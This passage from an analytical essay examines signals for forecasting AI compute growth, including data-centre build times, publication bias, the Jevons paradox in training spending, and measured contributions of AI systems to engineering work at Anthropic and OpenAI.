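Falling build times rank fourth, since a site can wait years for power before construction starts. The total time from decision to operation would be a better indicator, but outsiders rarely know when a company decided to build. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* suggests watching whether hyperscalers put new chips into storage instead of data centres, which would be a clear sign that buildings or power, not chips, had become the bottleneck.

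The best signal currently favours the pessimists. In April, SynMax estimated that American capacity additions would stay roughly flat in 2026 while capital spending doubled. In the table, a failure to keep up has a probability of 0.3 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second, which would turn even odds into 3 to 8. A forecaster should probably move less than that, because the estimate covered only one country and much of the money companies spent in 2026 pays for sites that open later.

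### Three errors

A forecast that extends the trend of 5x growth a year already includes fast engineering progress, because engineers had to keep improving software and construction to produce that trend. For instance, Nvidia's software raised utilisation by a factor of 1.6 in one year's benchmarks. Multiplying the 5x by this would count the same kind of progress twice, raising the forecast to 8x a year and shortening the time to a thousandfold increase from 4.3 years to 3.3. Only engineering progress faster than the trend requires should raise this forecast. However, a forecaster who is undecided between 5x and 2.5x can still learn something from progress that only keeps pace with the 5x trend.

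Fast building also doesn't prove that demand will last. A site that opened in 2026 mostly reflects what investors believed in 2024 or 2025, and crews can finish it on time whether or not customers will still want it in 2030. The telecoms boom left unused fibre in the same way. Revenue and chip rental prices are better evidence of demand. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the expense.

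A limit on spending can matter more to a forecast than any construction record. Suppose engineers build everything on time, but spending levels off after two years, as some banks expect. If training compute grew 5x a year until then and only 1.5x a year afterwards, from better chips alone, a thousandfold increase would take about 11 years. Developers could shorten this by giving training a larger share of their chips.

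The third error is to ignore unreported failures. Suppose developers publish 90% of their successes and 10% of their failures, and successes are as likely as in the first example. Among published results, 97% would be successes if engineering follows money and 86% if it slows growth. A reader who sees one more published success and doesn't know how many developers tried should move only to odds of about 1.1 to 1 that engineering follows money, not 2 to 1.

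If the reader knows that a developer attempted a large job, silence about the result is also evidence. With the same numbers, silence has a probability of 0.26 under the first hypothesis and 0.58 under the second, which roughly doubles the odds that engineering slows growth. Silence is weaker evidence in practice because developers also hide successes. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that companies have reasons not to reveal how fast they gain insights, since a fast pace would attract imitators and a slow one would be embarrassing.

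Record build times are also a poor guide to typical ones. If each of the 70 or so gigawatt sites proposed in the United States had just a 5% chance of being built extraordinarily fast, there would be a 97% chance that at least one would be. The first Colossus took 122 days, which shows what is possible but is weak evidence about the average site. Even careful measurements can lean towards optimism. For example, Epoch AI dates each construction milestone to the earliest point at which it expects the site to have reached it.

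### Whether cheaper training reduces spending

Better engineering makes training cheaper. A developer that raises utilisation from 40% to 54% can do the same run for about a quarter less. It will spend less if it only wants a model of a certain quality, but if it wants the best model on the market, it may use the saving for a larger run and may even raise its budget because each dollar buys more. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

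Which effect wins depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1%:

**Change in spending = (change in price)^(1 − elasticity)**

If the price of compute halves and the elasticity is 0.5, developers buy 1.4 times as much compute and spend 29% less. If the elasticity is 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more. Fast engineering therefore never reduces training compute in this formula, but it can increase the amount of money developers need.

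So far, spending has risen as training has become cheaper. The performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 1.49x a year, while spending on chips has grown about 1.7x a year. This is consistent with an elasticity above one but doesn't prove it, because companies were also gaining new chatbot customers and spending might have risen anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5 is some evidence against this, since it probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

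OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026, new security rules restricted work on the company's most capable models, known as Astra. In the following week, the chips allocated to training them by reinforcement learning fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers clearly had other uses for the freed compute. But the company had already paid for those chips, so we can't tell from this episode whether it would buy more or fewer of them if the price fell.

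Cheaper training will probably keep attracting money as long as larger models bring in more revenue, and start to reduce spending when they no longer do. A forecaster who assumes a fixed budget and a fixed rate of efficiency gains misses both possibilities.

### AI systems doing engineering work

AI systems could relieve the shortage of engineers, and both Anthropic and OpenAI published figures in 2026 on how much their own systems contribute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes one of these figures, an index in which Claude "leads" a piece of work if Claude can do most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

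| Developer's own measure | Value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8x | Counts lines, not their value |
| Anthropic: staff's estimate of their own output with AI | 4x (median) | 130 people judging themselves |
| Anthropic: AI research and development that Claude leads | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Based on internal messages and documents |
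| OpenAI: agents' working time per hour of human work | 3.1 hours | Counts time, not results |

Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity and expects that the fourfold estimate is also somewhat high. Self-reports deserve caution in any case. Cotra mentions a randomised trial by METR in which software developers worked more slowly with AI than without it, though she didn't expect that to last.

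Some of the evidence concerns the work that keeps a cluster running. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation, and in about two hours Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. At OpenAI, researchers now ask other teams for technical help less often, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. In both cases, AI seems to have saved time for engineers, who are scarce.

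But these systems still need people. OpenAI found that someone had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. According to Mint, Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any area of research and development that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. This is compatible with eight times as much code, because speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would take:

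**0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.56 of the original time**

That is a speed-up of 1.8x, and even instant coding would only double the pace, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is now the constraint at Anthropic.

Compute can be the next constraint. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), this depends on whether compute and AI labour are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. A thousand extra engineers can't test their ideas without chips to run the experiments on. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any other month since records began in January 2025, but its compute had also grown a lot, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI agents.

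The agents need chips too. OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by use of agents, uses more than $600 of AI computing a day at customer prices. At October's rental price, that would rent nine H100s around the clock. OpenAI's real cost is lower because customer prices include a profit, but the agents still compete with training runs for the same hardware.

The relief is also mostly limited to software. A coding agent can't replace a site's electricians or deliver a turbine. Anthropic itself says that chip production, the power grid or the connections between chips might limit AI progress. The hypothesis that engineering slows growth rests mainly on construction and parts, so an impressive coding agent is about equally likely whether money or engineering is the limit, and should hardly change the odds. If sites got connected to power faster, with AI doing the planning and permit applications,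 that would be much better evidence.
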